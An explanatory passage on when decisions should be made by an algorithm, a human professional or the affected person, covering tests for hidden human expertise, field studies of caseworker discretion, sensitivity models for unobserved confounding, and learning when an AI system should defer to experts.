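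The effort of applying can improve or worsen targeting, depending on who finds it hardest. In Indonesia, having to apply mostly deterred people who weren't poor, but making the application slightly more burdensome didn't improve targeting further. A long form or a trip across town is harder for someone with small children and no car, who may also need help most. Zhou suggests that language, childcare and transport could explain why some SNAP recipients respond less to reminders.

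Campos, Bruhn and colleagues (2026), in *Who Chooses and Who Benefits?*, found a similar problem in US public schools. Most districts that offer a choice of schools require families to opt in. These systems are harder to navigate, and the students who use them tend to be more advantaged. Applying was burdensome, and the students who stood to gain most were less likely to apply. In the paper's simulations, better information and cheaper travel helped only a little, while changing the opt-in rule produced the largest gains in achievement.

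Misinformation is a different problem, because people may follow through perfectly on a choice based on a false belief. A jobseeker may turn down a course because she wrongly thinks it requires a diploma, or take it because she wrongly thinks it guarantees a job. Free choice can also work badly when people simply lack information. If people in type A didn't know whether the course suited them and 70% enrolled anyway, the effect would be +2.0 both for those who enrolled and for those who didn't. Free choice would then be worth 1.4 before costs, less than admitting everyone. In the bargaining experiment, the instructions deliberately left out that the AI model played better than people do, so participants had to judge from a few games whether to trust it. Their preferences might have differed if they had seen its record.

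A side payment can lead well-informed people to choose badly from the planner's point of view, as the stipend does in type B. The rebate had a similar weakness. A household that planned to be away in the last week of August could apply, use almost no electricity and collect the money without changing its plans. The programme would still have to spend 291 yen on that household.

Instead of taking the choice away, the employment service could remove the bad incentive by paying the stipend to everyone in type B, whether or not they took the course. If they then chose as people in type A do, the value of free choice would rise from 0.3 to 2.9, and they would replace the caseworker, at 2.6, as the best decider. Taxpayers would pay for the extra stipends, but the recipients would gain the same amount.

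## Finding out whether people know something the model does not

Paying the stipend to everyone helps in type B only because jobseekers there know whether the course suits them. A real service can't assume that jobseekers or caseworkers have such knowledge. It has to find out whether they know something useful and whether that should change the decision.

### What private information is worth

The value of private information is the expected result of deciding with it minus the result of the best decision without it. Let *z* be what a person knows about a case of type *x*, and let *Y*(*a*) be the outcome of action *a*. Then

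value of information = E[ maxₐ E(*Y*(*a*) | *x*, *z*) ] − maxₐ E(*Y*(*a*) | *x*).

The first term is the average result when the best action is chosen separately for each thing the person might know, while the second uses one action for the whole type.

In the training example, knowing exactly whom the course suits would add 3.0 per case in type A (5.0 minus the model's 2.0) but only 0.6 in type C (9.0 minus 8.4). Each interview subtracts 0.5, so even a caseworker who never made a mistake would add just 0.1 per case in type C.

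Real caseworkers make mistakes. If a caseworker errs at the same rate *e* with suited and unsuited people, her decisions are worth 5 − 8*e* in type A and 9 − 9.6*e* in type C. If we ignore her time, her decisions are better than the model's in type A when she errs in fewer than 37.5% of cases, and in type C when she errs in fewer than 6.25%. Counting her time lowers these limits to about 31% and 1%. A caseworker who is right nine times out of ten is therefore far better than the model in type A but worse in type C.

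Information can't harm a service that uses it well, because the service can always ignore it, but the information can easily be worth nothing. In the original example, the caseworker turns away 25 of every 100 people in type C. The course suits 72% of those 25, compared with 90% of the whole type, so she has clearly noticed something relevant. But the course is worth taking whenever the chance that it suits someone exceeds 37.5%, so what she has noticed shouldn't change the decision. In the off-switch game, a model of when a machine should let a person stop it, the answer depends on a similar comparison.

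### Knowledge, noise and bias

Three hypothetical caseworkers each turn away 45 of every 100 type A people, all of whom the model would admit. The first has learned something in her interviews, and 35 of the 45 she refuses are unsuited to the course. The second decides by mood. The third refuses people from a particular neighbourhood, where the course suits the same share of people as elsewhere. All three depart from the model's advice equally often, but the first caseworker's decisions are worth 3.1 before costs, while those of the other two are worth 1.1.

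The service therefore learns very little from counting overrides. To separate noise from bias, it could give a caseworker the same file twice, some months apart. The second caseworker, whose decisions are noisy, would often change her answer, while the third, who is biased, would not. Noise can also have a systematic cause. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) cites Eren and Mocan's finding that judges in Louisiana gave longer juvenile sentences after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly.

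Comparing the accuracy of people and models doesn't show whether people know something the model does not, either. Suppose an outcome is the sum of one recorded number and one unrecorded number. A model learns the recorded number's effect exactly. An expert sees both numbers but only notices whether each is positive or negative. Alur and colleagues show that the model can be much more accurate than the expert, even though only she sees half of what drives the outcome. An organisation that looked only at accuracy would automate the task and lose her information about the unrecorded number.

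### The swap test

Their test looks for this kind of knowledge. If two patients have identical records, no model that uses those records can tell them apart. A doctor who admits one and discharges the other is either guessing or using information that isn't in the records. If she is guessing, her decisions would have fitted the outcomes just as well if they were swapped.

The test pairs up patients who have identical records and swaps the two decisions in each pair with a probability of one half. It repeats this many times (1,000 in the study) and counts the errors in each reshuffled set of decisions. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than almost all the reshuffled sets, the doctors probably knew something that wasn't in the records.

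Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 people who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. Doctors can use the Glasgow-Blatchford Score to judge who needs to stay in hospital. It is a simple sum based on nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days.

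| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score looks at least as good as the doctors. But among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical records, both the decisions and the outcomes differed in 44. In 42 of those, the doctors had admitted the patient who turned out to need it and sent the other home. Guessing would have gotten about 22 right.

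The doctors' advantage may be smaller than it looks. A patient in hospital may have an urgent procedure that a patient with the same bleeding at home would not, and the procedure then counts as proof that the admission was right. The hospitals reduced this problem by having a separate specialist decide on procedures, and the researchers could see which patients came back after being sent home. Even so, the test works best when the decision doesn't affect the outcome.

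The test also doesn't measure how much the knowledge would improve decisions. In type C, the service should admit everyone, even though the caseworker would pass the test easily. When she admits exactly one person from a pair in which one is suited and the other is not, she picks the suited person about nine times out of ten.

Sometimes the organisation can find out what the private information is and start recording it. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, and the score doesn't include them. If the doctors turned out to be using this information, the hospital could add a question about blood thinners to the form, and a new model that included the answers might reduce the need for the doctors' judgment.

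### When no two cases are alike

The more facts a record contains, the fewer patients share an identical one. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) sorted 2,893 of the bleeding patients by the same nine facts and got 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. That is enough data to show that doctors know something the model does not, on average, but not to identify the patients for whom they do. If the doctors knew nothing extra, testing each group at the usual 5% level would still produce about 33 false positives. The problem is worse for X-rays, since no two images are the same.

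Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace identical cases with cases that look alike to every model in a chosen class, such as all small decision trees. Formally, a group *S* qualifies if, for every model *f* in the class,

|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* in *S*)| ≤ α,

where *X* is the recorded data, *Y* is the outcome and α is a small number. Within the group, no model's predictions go up and down with the outcome by more than a trivial amount. If the expert's judgements do, she is adding something.

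They also prove a minimum for how much her judgement improves prediction. Within the group, predicting the outcome from her judgement gives an average squared error below that of any model in the class by at least four times the squared covariance between her judgement and the outcome, minus 2α. Out of every 100 people in type A, the caseworker admits 40 who are suited, while admitting the same total number at random would include 27.5 who are suited. The covariance is therefore 0.125, and her judgement reduces the squared error from 0.25 by at least 0.0625. In type C, the covariance is 0.045, and the guaranteed reduction from 0.09 is only about 0.008.

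Alur and colleagues tried the method on diagnosing a partly or fully collapsed lung from chest X-rays. Radiologists were no more accurate than the models on average, but their judgement improved the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and the method could identify those patients in advance. In the emergency-room data, grouping together patients whom small decision trees can't tell apart produced just seven groups, few enough that someone could decide for each group whether to ask a doctor.

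The result of the test depends on which class of models people are compared with. A doctor who outperforms every small decision tree may have learned something from examining the patient, or she may just be combining the recorded facts in a way that small trees can't. A larger model could learn to combine them that way too. An organisation that replaces its model should repeat the test, because some of what its staff appeared to know beyond the records may have been in them.

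### Outcomes that nobody sees

The records often lack the outcomes these tests need. A judge who jails a defendant never learns whether the defendant would have come back for trial. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, a study of Swedish jobseekers, credits the 2018 work of Kleinberg and colleagues on bail with analyzing the problem.

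Assuming that refused people would have done as well as admitted people with the same records gives the wrong answer when the caseworker knows something relevant that the model does not. In type A, the course suits 73% of the people the caseworker admits but only 22% of those she refuses. An analyst who applied the 73% figure to everyone she refuses would conclude that each of them had lost 5.6 on average, and would recommend admitting them all. In fact, they would have lost 2.4 each by taking the course. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, point out that the usual corrections for missing outcomes assume that people see nothing relevant that the model lacks. An organisation therefore can't use these corrections to find out whether people do.

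If cases reach caseworkers at random, each caseworker gets about the same mix of people, so differences in their results come from their decisions. If two caseworkers turn away the same share of people, the one whose admitted people do better is better at choosing whom to admit.

Comparing a caseworker with an algorithm takes another step, because the algorithm would have left some people to look for work alone whom she did not. Suppose that, among jobseekers with the same records, caseworkers who leave 60% to search alone see 70% of those find a job, while caseworkers who leave 80% to search alone see 65% find one. If the trend continues in a straight line, 60% would find a job if everyone in the group searched alone. That figure is needed to judge an algorithm that would have left them all to search alone. Rambjer uses an extrapolation method that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed in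 2023. Such estimates are safest when some caseworkers already come close to what the algorithm would do, and they also require that caseworkers affect people's prospects only through the decision itself.

An experiment that overrides caseworkers' decisions at random avoids the extrapolation. Where neither is available, an organisation can only put limits on what the missing outcomes might have been.

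### Where discretion hurt

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's pretrial recommendations. According to Rambjer, they found that this discretion made decisions less accurate on average.

Her own study covers the Swedish employment service in 2022. An algorithm there estimates each jobseeker's chance of finding work and recommends support programmes for those with the worst prospects, unlike AMAS, which was meant to favour people with middling prospects. Caseworkers see the recommendation and may depart from it. Jobseekers book their first meeting without knowing which caseworker they will see, and the service then assigns caseworkers more or less at random.

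Rambjer's first measure is the employment rate among people whom the service leaves to look for work on their own. For a given number of programme places, a higher rate means more places went to people who needed them. Caseworkers' departures from the algorithm lowered this rate by 1.3 percentage points, or 2.2%, and only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. More departures were also associated with lower overall employment.

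Caseworkers knew something about who would find a job, so bad prediction is probably not the main reason for this result. They have to record why they reject a recommendation, so Rambjer could pick out the people who were left to search alone because their caseworker thought their chances were good. These people found work more often than a random selection would have. The caseworkers seem to have been pursuing other aims as well.

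One such aim may have been balance between groups. The algorithm recommended programmes for immigrants more often than their prospects justified, and caseworkers gave more places to people born in Sweden. Caseworkers who thought the algorithm unfair could defend this choice, but employment fell among the Swedish-born people they meant to help and did not change among immigrants.

The service's algorithm also predicts the wrong thing for some purposes. It predicts a person's chance of finding work without help, which is different from how much help would raise that chance. Caseworkers could in principle have improved on the algorithm by spotting the people who would gain most from a programme, even if those people weren't the neediest. There is no sign in the employment results that they did this on average.

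### Where discretion helped

Child protection workers in the United States have a similar task, with much higher stakes. They have minutes to decide whether a report of abuse or neglect warrants a visit to the family. Grimon and Mills (2026) ran a trial of 4,681 cases in one county, described in *Better Together?*. For randomly chosen families, teams of workers could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would end up in foster care within two years, and they were free to ignore it. For the other families, they had only their usual information.

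Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score, although the teams investigated the same share of families. The teams did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores. The score was based on past records and could not include what the caller had just reported. The teams' notes suggest that it saved them from digging through a family's history, so they could concentrate on the call and on what had changed at home.

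This is strong evidence that the score helped the workers. The evidence that the workers improved on the score is weaker, because no families had their cases decided by the algorithm alone, which would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone, and if a high score had made an investigation compulsory. Workers with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have in either case.

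Peru's environmental enforcement agency directly compared managers with an algorithm at assigning cases to legal analysts. Managers normally assigned cases as they saw fit, but in the second half of 2023 the agency randomly chose some analysts to receive lists of cases from an algorithm instead. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) followed 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. The algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by about 5 percentage points, from roughly 40%, and had no detectable effect on fines or appeals.

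Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, and the algorithm ended that pattern. It also evened out workloads, so the result doesn't measure the value of the managers' knowledge alone. Some of that knowledge was readily available. The agency ran the algorithm before hiring 34 of the analysts, so the algorithm could not take their experience into account. A version that used the staff list might have done better, although managers also knew who wrote well and who coped with deadlines.

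In a cheaper use of the same algorithm, the agency showed analysts a suggested completion date for each of a random selection of cases. This raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points, mainly in cases that managers had assigned.

College advising shows how hard it is to prove that discretion helped. In a randomised trial at Georgia State University, five specially trained advisers worked with 520 students, using an early-warning system that flagged those at risk, while 517 other students had ordinary advice. After six years, the graduation rate was 7% higher in the first group. The same trial found no significant benefit at any of the ten other institutions that took part.

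In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) tested whether the advisers' own knowledge played a part. They applied a version of the swap test to 20 kinds of action that advisers recorded, such as telling a student to change their timetable or see a careers counsellor. Among students who looked alike in the data, five of these kinds were associated with grades or with staying at university. Those five made up about two-thirds of the advisers' actions.

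But an adviser's action is meant to change the outcome, which undermines the test. If advisers assigned tutoring at random and tutoring worked, tutored students would get better grades even though the advisers knew nothing about them. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of actions and outcomes alone can never establish that advisers targeted their help well. The advisers' written comments make good targeting plausible here, because they mention money troubles, personal circumstances and career plans that the university's data left out.

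The studies differ in too many ways to say when discretion helps in general, but having a clear source of extra information may matter. The child protection teams had a phone call and the Peruvian managers had daily contact with staff, while the Swedish caseworkers had a remote meeting with someone they had never met.

People may not use extra information well, even when they are told they have it. In an online experiment by Holstein and colleagues, 664 people predicted house prices with help from a model that lacked some facts about each house. Reminders of what the model lacked changed how people combined its predictions with their own judgement, but did not make them more accurate. People with little experience of house prices got worse if they learned about the gaps only during training. In every group, though, people with the model were more accurate than the model alone.

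### Using the human's intention as data

A service doesn't have to choose between obeying the caseworker and ignoring her. Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, propose asking her what she would do and giving her answer to the algorithm as one more fact about the case. The algorithm then picks the action with the best expected outcome for people with those records and that answer:

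*g*(*a*′, *x*) = the action *a* that maximises E(*Y*(*a*) | intended action = *a*′, *x*).

In type C, even the people the caseworker would refuse would gain 5.5 on average, so the algorithm admits everyone and scores 8.4, compared with 7.0 before costs if she decides. In type A, the people she would refuse would lose 2.4 on average, so the algorithm follows her intended decision and scores 3.1, compared with 2.0 for the model.

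The method can't do worse on average than the model alone, because the service can still take the same action whatever the caseworker answers. It can't do worse than the caseworker alone either, because the service can always do what she intends. But both guarantees assume that she answers honestly and that asking her doesn't lower the score. An interview lowers the score by 0.5, so asking her about everyone in type C would reduce it from 8.4 to 7.9 without changing any decisions. The service should ask only where her answer might change the decision.

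A third possibility is to do the opposite of what the person intends. If the harm to an unsuited person is 12, the course hurts the average type B jobseeker who wants it and would help the average one who doesn't.

| Case type | Whose intention | Effect on those they would enrol | Effect on those they would leave out | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Caseworker | +5.6 | −2.4 | What she intends |
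| C | Caseworker | +9.4 | +5.5 | Admits everyone |
| B, with harm at 12 | Jobseeker | −2.8 | +1.75 | The opposite of what they intend |

Doing the opposite is worth 0.7 per case, compared with 0 for admitting nobody. Stensrud and colleagues suggest treating such a result as a warning that something is badly wrong with current practice. They give the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, the 19th-century doctor who noticed that women in prestigious teaching hospitals were more likely to die of childbed fever. Doctors there were coming straight from autopsies without washing their hands. The right response was for them to wash their hands, rather than to keep sending women to less prestigious hospitals. In type B, the right response would be to change how the stipend works.

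To apply the method, the service has to know how people would have done if the caseworker had been overruled. It can work this out from her past decisions together with an ordinary experiment, even if nobody asked for her opinion during the experiment. Suppose a trial that admits people in type C at random finds an average score of 8.4 for those admitted. The service's records show that she used to admit 75% of the type and that they averaged 9.36. The people she used to refuse must account for the difference:

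(8.4 − 0.75 × 9.36) ÷ 0.25 = 5.52.

This fills in the missing outcomes even if the people she refused were unlike the people she admitted, as long as the trial and the records cover the same kind of jobseeker.

Stensrud and colleagues tried the method on records of 13,011 patients whom British hospitals had assessed for intensive care. They had no experiment, so they used differences in how full the units were, assuming that a free bed affects survival only by making admission more likely. About 86% of the patients survived for seven days. They estimated that 93% would have survived under a rule that used only the recorded data, and 97% under one that also used the doctor's decision. But the 95% intervals were 40% to 100% and 77% to 100%, so the study illustrates the method without showing that it saves lives. The records also show whether patients were admitted rather than whether the doctor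 wanted to admit them, and some may have missed out only because there was no bed.

With so little certainty, a hospital could easily get the rule wrong and do worse than its doctors, because the guarantee applies to the true averages, which the hospital can only estimate.

### Whether people would go on giving real answers

The caseworker may also behave differently once her answer is only an input to the algorithm, an objection that Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026) raise to the earlier proposal in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*. If she can't act on her judgement, she has little reason to state it or even to form one, and she may stop trying after seeing the algorithm contradict her many times.

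If she stopped listening in interviews and said yes to a random 55% of people, it would do no harm in type C, because the algorithm ignores her answer there. In type A, an algorithm that kept following her would score 1.1 before costs. The model alone would score 2.0, so asking her would leave the service worse off.

Dishonesty is a smaller risk as long as the algorithm either does what people say or ignores it, since nobody can get a better result in their own case by lying. If a rule did the opposite of what people said, jobseekers in type B who wanted the stipend would soon learn to say that they didn't want the course, and the 0.7 would disappear. The rule would also put people on a course they had just declined, which a service that needs their consent can't do.

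The 2026 paper proposes letting people make real decisions for a while. Under its *initiation regime*, the human decides until switching to the algorithm is expected to give better results. The algorithm then decides, using the person's records and the human's earlier choices, which are informative because they had consequences. The best switching point can differ from one person to the next. Because the options include never switching and switching at the start, the best regime of this kind can't do worse on average than the human or the algorithm alone.

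The paper's main example is treatment for back pain. In a trial with 630 patients, researchers randomly assigned each patient to a drug or supported self-care, and three months later to either exercise with manual therapy or a psychological therapy. Nobody recorded what the doctors would have chosen, so the paper considers a hypothetical version of the study that adds data on 1,000 patients whose doctors did choose. The algorithm could then use a doctor's choice of the first treatment as a clue about the patient when it picks the second.

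This only partly answers the objection. At the moment of switching, the best regime still uses the decision the human was about to make, and a doctor who expects to be overruled may not give that decision much thought. The approach also needs a series of decisions, but assigning a training place involves only one. With no earlier choice to learn from, the service must again ask the caseworker for an opinion it may not follow.

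For single decisions, Stensrud and colleagues describe a gentler arrangement, in which the caseworker still decides. Before she makes up her mind, the algorithm shows her what it would recommend for each answer she might give. In type A it would support either decision, while in type C it would show her that people she is inclined to refuse usually do well on the course. Because the decision is still hers, she has good reason to think about the case, and the service meets any duty to have a human decide, as long as she really does so. However, the guarantee no longer holds, because nobody knows in advance how she will use the advice. The service would have to measure her decisions before and after she sees it.

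## Choosing a decider when hidden information cannot be measured

Many organisations can't run an experiment and have no record of what their caseworkers or clients intended. They have only old files showing what people did and how they fared afterwards. These files aren't enough to determine who should decide, but an organisation can estimate how misleading they might be and look for a choice of decider that would still be sound if they were that misleading.

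### Why past records mislead

Suppose a college offers extra tutoring before an exam. In one case type, half of the students signed up, and 60% of them passed. Of the half who declined, 50% passed. An AI system that attributed the whole difference to tutoring would estimate that tutoring raises the pass rate by 10 percentage points. It would assign everyone to tutoring and predict a 60% pass rate, 5 points higher than the 55% when students choose.

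But the students who signed up may have been more motivated, and might have passed just as often without tutoring. Or they may have signed up because they were struggling, in which case tutoring helped them by more than 10 points. The files would look the same either way. Researchers call this problem *unobserved confounding*. It occurs when past decisions depended on unrecorded facts that also affect outcomes, as they did for the people the caseworker refused.

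### The marginal sensitivity model

The *marginal sensitivity model*, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, puts a limit on how much the hidden facts mattered. Let *e*(*x*) be the share of case type *x* that took the treatment, and *e*(*x*, *u*) the share among those members of the type who also have the hidden facts *u*. The model assumes that, among people who are alike in both *x* and *u*, taking the treatment had nothing to do with how they would fare with or without it. It also assumes that

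1/Λ ≤ [*e*(*x*, *u*) / (1 − *e*(*x*, *u*))] ÷ [*e*(*x*) / (1 − *e*(*x*))] ≤ Λ.

Each expression in square brackets is the odds of taking the treatment. The *sensitivity parameter* Λ (lambda), which is at least 1, is the largest factor by which the hidden facts could have raised or lowered those odds.

At the college, the odds of signing up are 1 to 1. If Λ is 1.5, hidden facts can move them as far as 3 to 2 or 2 to 3, so every student had between a 40% and a 60% chance of signing up. If Λ is 1, every student had a 50% chance, as in a coin toss, so a plain comparison of the two groups is fair.

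The training example, where everyone's hidden suitability is known, shows how large Λ can be. In type A, the caseworker admits 80% of suited people (odds of 4 to 1) and 55% of people overall (odds of about 1.2 to 1). Dividing the first odds by the second gives about 3.3.

| Case type | Who decides | Smallest Λ that fits |
|---|---|---|
| A | Caseworker | 3.3 |
| A | Person | 3.9 |
| B | Person | 1.6 |
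| C | Caseworker | 7.0 |

The caseworker is equally skilled in types A and C, but she admits so many people in type C that a refusal there is a much stronger sign of what she knows. A Λ of 1.5 is therefore a modest allowance for deciders who know a lot. A large Λ doesn't show that deciders use their knowledge well, and the jobseekers in type B don't use theirs well.

### Deriving the bounds

A college offers tutoring to 200 students, and 100 sign up while 100 decline. It needs to know how many of those who declined would have passed with tutoring. By Bayes' rule, a limit on the odds of signing up also limits how much the two groups can differ. Any kind of student must be between 1/Λ and Λ times as common among those who declined as among those who signed up.

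Of the students who signed up, 60 passed and 40 failed. With Λ at 1.5, at most 40 × 1.5 = 60 of the 100 students who declined would fail even with tutoring, so at least 40 would pass. At least 40 ÷ 1.5 = 26.7 would fail, so at most 73.3 would pass.

Without tutoring, 50 of these students passed. Tutoring would therefore change their pass rate by between −10 and +23.3 points. They are half of the case type, so tutoring everyone would change the overall pass rate by between −5 and +11.7 points compared with letting students choose.

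| Λ | Pass rate of those who declined, if tutored | Tutoring everyone compared with free choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | +5 points |
| 1.25 | 50% to 68% | 0 to +9 |
| 1.5 | 40% to 73.3% | −5 to +11.7 |
| 2 | 30% to 80% | −10 to +15 |

For values of Λ up to 1.5, the lowest possible pass rate among those who declined, if they had been tutored, is (100 − 40Λ)%. At Λ = 1.25, this equals their actual pass rate of 50%. Above that value, tutoring everyone might do harm.

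*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas that also cover outcomes with more than two values, such as earnings. The worst average that untreated people could have had with the treatment is a weighted average of treated people's outcomes. It multiplies the weight of the lowest 1/(1 + Λ) of those outcomes by Λ and divides the weight of the rest by Λ. The best average gives the extra weight to the highest 1/(1 + Λ) instead. At a Λ of 1.5, the lowest 40% of outcomes get the extra weight, and at the college these are exactly the 40 failures.

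If *m* is the average outcome of the treated people and *m*⁻ is the reweighted one, the lowest average that could result from treating everyone is

*e*(*x*) × *m* + (1 − *e*(*x*)) × *m*⁻.

For tutoring, this is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 50%. The bounds can't be tighter without more information, because for each bound, some set of hidden facts that fits both the files and the chosen Λ would produce it.

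### Maximin and minimax regret

The college could also abolish the tutoring. Half of those who declined it passed, so by the same reasoning between 33.3% and 66.7% of those who signed up would have passed without it. The overall pass rate would then be between 41.7% and 58.3%.

| Policy, with Λ at 1.5 | Lowest pass rate | Highest pass rate | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor everyone | 50% | 66.7% | 8.3 points |
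| Let students choose | 55% | 55% | 11.7 points |
| Tutor nobody | 41.7% | 58.3% | 25 points |

*Maximin* picks free choice because it has the best worst case. The college has already seen what happens when students choose, so its estimate for that policy is a single number. Its estimates for the other two policies depend on how students would have fared under options they didn't choose.

*Minimax regret* compares each option with whatever would have been best. Tutoring everyone has its largest regret, 8.3 points, if its pass rate is 50% and tutoring nobody would have produced 58.3%. Free choice has its largest regret, 11.7 points, if tutoring everyone would have produced 66.7%. Minimax regret therefore still favours tutoring everyone, and does so until Λ reaches 1.75.

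The disagreement is about values. Under minimax regret, a student who fails because of compulsory tutoring counts as no worse than one who fails for lack of it. If the college thinks harm it imposes is more than 1.4 times as bad as a benefit it fails to provide, letting students choose has the smaller worst-case regret.

When Λ is above 1.75, minimax regret also makes the choice between tutoring everyone and free choice depend on whether tutoring nobody is an option, even though the college would never pick it. If the college rules out tutoring nobody, the worst regret from tutoring everyone falls to 5 points, and tutoring everyone then beats free choice however large Λ is.

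### Worst-case rules for job training and preschool

Jin and colleagues consider two worst-case criteria for an organisation deciding whether to treat people. *Worst-case welfare* ranks each option by its lowest possible average, so the college would tutor everyone, because 50% is higher than 41.7%. *Worst-case improvement* is the smallest possible gain from treatment over treating nobody. At the college, this is 50 − 58.3 = −8.3 points, so the college would tutor nobody. The two criteria lead to opposite decisions from the same files and the same Λ.

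To apply either criterion to real records, their method first estimates how likely each person was to get the treatment and the high and low ends of the outcomes for similar people. It combines these estimates into a score for each person so that small errors in the estimates largely cancel out. It then searches for a simple rule with the best average score. Four times as many records halve the guaranteed limit on how far the rule falls short of the best one. Here, "best" means best in the worst case, and only if the chosen Λ is large enough.

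In simulations where the true Λ was about 4.5, a standard method that ignores confounding treated 95% of people. Worst-case improvement led to better average outcomes than worst-case welfare when the researchers assumed too small a Λ, but worst-case welfare did better when the assumed Λ was too large.

Jin and colleagues then used records from the National Job Training Partnership Act study, which followed 9,223 disadvantaged American adults. A lottery decided who was eligible for training, but only about 65% of the eligible people took part. Those who did may have been more motivated or had fewer problems with childcare and transport. The outcome was earnings over 30 months, minus $1,216 for the training. The rule could use only education and previous earnings.

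With Λ at 1, the best rule assigned training to nearly everyone. With Λ at 2, the worst-case welfare criterion limited training to people with at least 10.5 years of education and previous earnings below $35,144. The worst-case improvement criterion assigned training to almost nobody once Λ reached 1.5. These results are of limited help because the researchers' procedure for choosing Λ gave 4.5 for worst-case welfare, and that criterion assigned training to only about 4.6% of people once Λ reached 2.5.

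For comparison, a minimax-regret rule based on the lottery assigned about 96% of people to training. Jin and colleagues object that such a high share gives little guidance on whom to target. But assigning most people to training is a good rule if training helps most people.

Their other application is Head Start, a federal preschool programme for low-income American children. Of the 3,826 children in the data, 755 attended Head Start, 2,020 went to another preschool and 1,051 went to none. The outcome was the score on a vocabulary test. With Λ at 1, the best rule assigned nobody to Head Start and assigned poor children to fee-charging preschools. At 3.6, the value the researchers chose, it assigned 7.6% of children to Head Start, mainly those from poorer families whose mothers had low scores on an aptitude test, and assigned most of the others to no preschool.

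Jin and colleagues welcome this result because it fits the programme's mission. That fit counts in the result's favour, but it isn't evidence that the children would learn more words. Comparing worst cases also tends to penalise an option that few similar people took, because more of its outcomes are unknown.

### When free choice is one of the options

An appendix to the same paper adds free choice as an option, as in the rebate experiment. Under worst-case welfare, the organisation may impose the treatment only if it would help the average non-taker even in the worst case. It may withhold it only if the treatment would harm the average taker even in the best case, and otherwise people choose for themselves. These are the rebate study's conditions for free choice, with the most cautious estimates instead of measured effects.

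With Λ at 1.5, tutoring could lower the pass rate by 10 points among students who declined it, so the college must not require it. Tutoring could also raise the pass rate by as much as 26.7 points among those who signed up, so the college must not withhold it. Without the option of free choice, the college would have had to make everyone attend under the same criterion.

In both datasets, a small increase in doubt about the records, from Λ = 1 to Λ = 1.5, changed the rule from letting nobody choose to letting more than 90% choose. In the job-training data, the rule at 1 imposed training on 93.5% of applicants and excluded the rest, while at 1.5 it let 98.5% choose. In the Head Start data, the share left to choose rose from zero at 1 to 91.2% at 1.5 and 95.7% from 2 upwards.

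The job-training data are a poor test of letting people choose, though. The analysis treats what actually happened as the result of free choice, but 59% of the people who took no training had lost the eligibility lottery, and the programme would have been open to them if people had been allowed to choose.

Jin and colleagues' formulas imply that worst-case improvement leaves fewer people to choose than worst-case welfare does, although the paper says the opposite. Worst-case improvement compares each option with treating nobody, so treating nobody always scores zero and any other option must do better than that even in its worst case. At the college, free choice might do 3.3 points worse than tutoring nobody, so a college using this criterion would abolish the tutoring even though the files contain no sign that it does harm. If the college measured improvement from free choice instead, free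 choice would score zero and win.

### Dividing cases between an AI system and a human

The same model can help decide when an AI system should defer to a professional. *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) starts from records of human decisions. These records directly show how well the humans did, but leave uncertain how well an AI system would have done, because it would sometimes have chosen a different treatment.

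In their small example, restated here as benefits, half of the patients gain 2 if treated and 0 if not. The other half gain 0 if treated and 1 if not. A doctor can tell the two groups apart and picks the right option 80% of the time, so her patients gain 1.2 on average. The AI system can't tell the groups apart, and if it treated everyone, the average gain would be 1.0. But the treated patients in the doctor's records gained 1.6 on average, because 80% of them were the kind who benefit. An AI system that relied on that average would take over from her and treat everyone, lowering the average gain from 1.2 to 1.0.

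The doctor's choices in this example correspond to a Λ of 4. At that value, treating everyone could be worth as little as 1.0, which is less than the doctor's 1.2, so the method leaves the decision with her.

The full method learns which cases to pass to a human and, at the same time, what the AI system should do with the rest. It repeatedly finds the hidden facts, within the limit set by Λ, that would make the current plan look worst, then adjusts the plan to do better against them. With enough data and a large enough Λ, a plan that beats the humans, or an existing automated policy, in this worst case will also do so in practice. A more elaborate version sends each case to a particular expert and gives each expert a separate Λ, since some seek out more information than others.

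Gao and Yin tested the method in four settings.

| Setting | Human decisions | Source of the hidden information |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | Simulated | Built into the simulation |
| 10,459 applications for home-equity credit | Three simulated loan officers | Built into the simulation |
| 7,288 stroke patients given aspirin, with or without heparin | Three simulated doctors | Built into the simulation |
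| Sentences to label as scientific or not | Five real annotators | Researchers deleted some records to create confounding |

In the artificial data, the combined system did better than humans alone when the assumed Λ was close to the true one. A cautious AI system without humans almost never beat humans alone. In the lending and stroke tests, the new method did best when it was given the right Λ, and it still did better than never treating anyone when Λ was set too large. Choosing among individual experts helped further when the experts differed. With the real annotators, the method did best over a wide range of assumed Λ values.

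These tests show that the method works when its assumptions hold. They provide much less evidence about real professionals, because the simulated experts' hidden information was a clue to which option was better in each case. Only the annotators made real decisions, and the researchers assigned the gains and losses that followed from each label.

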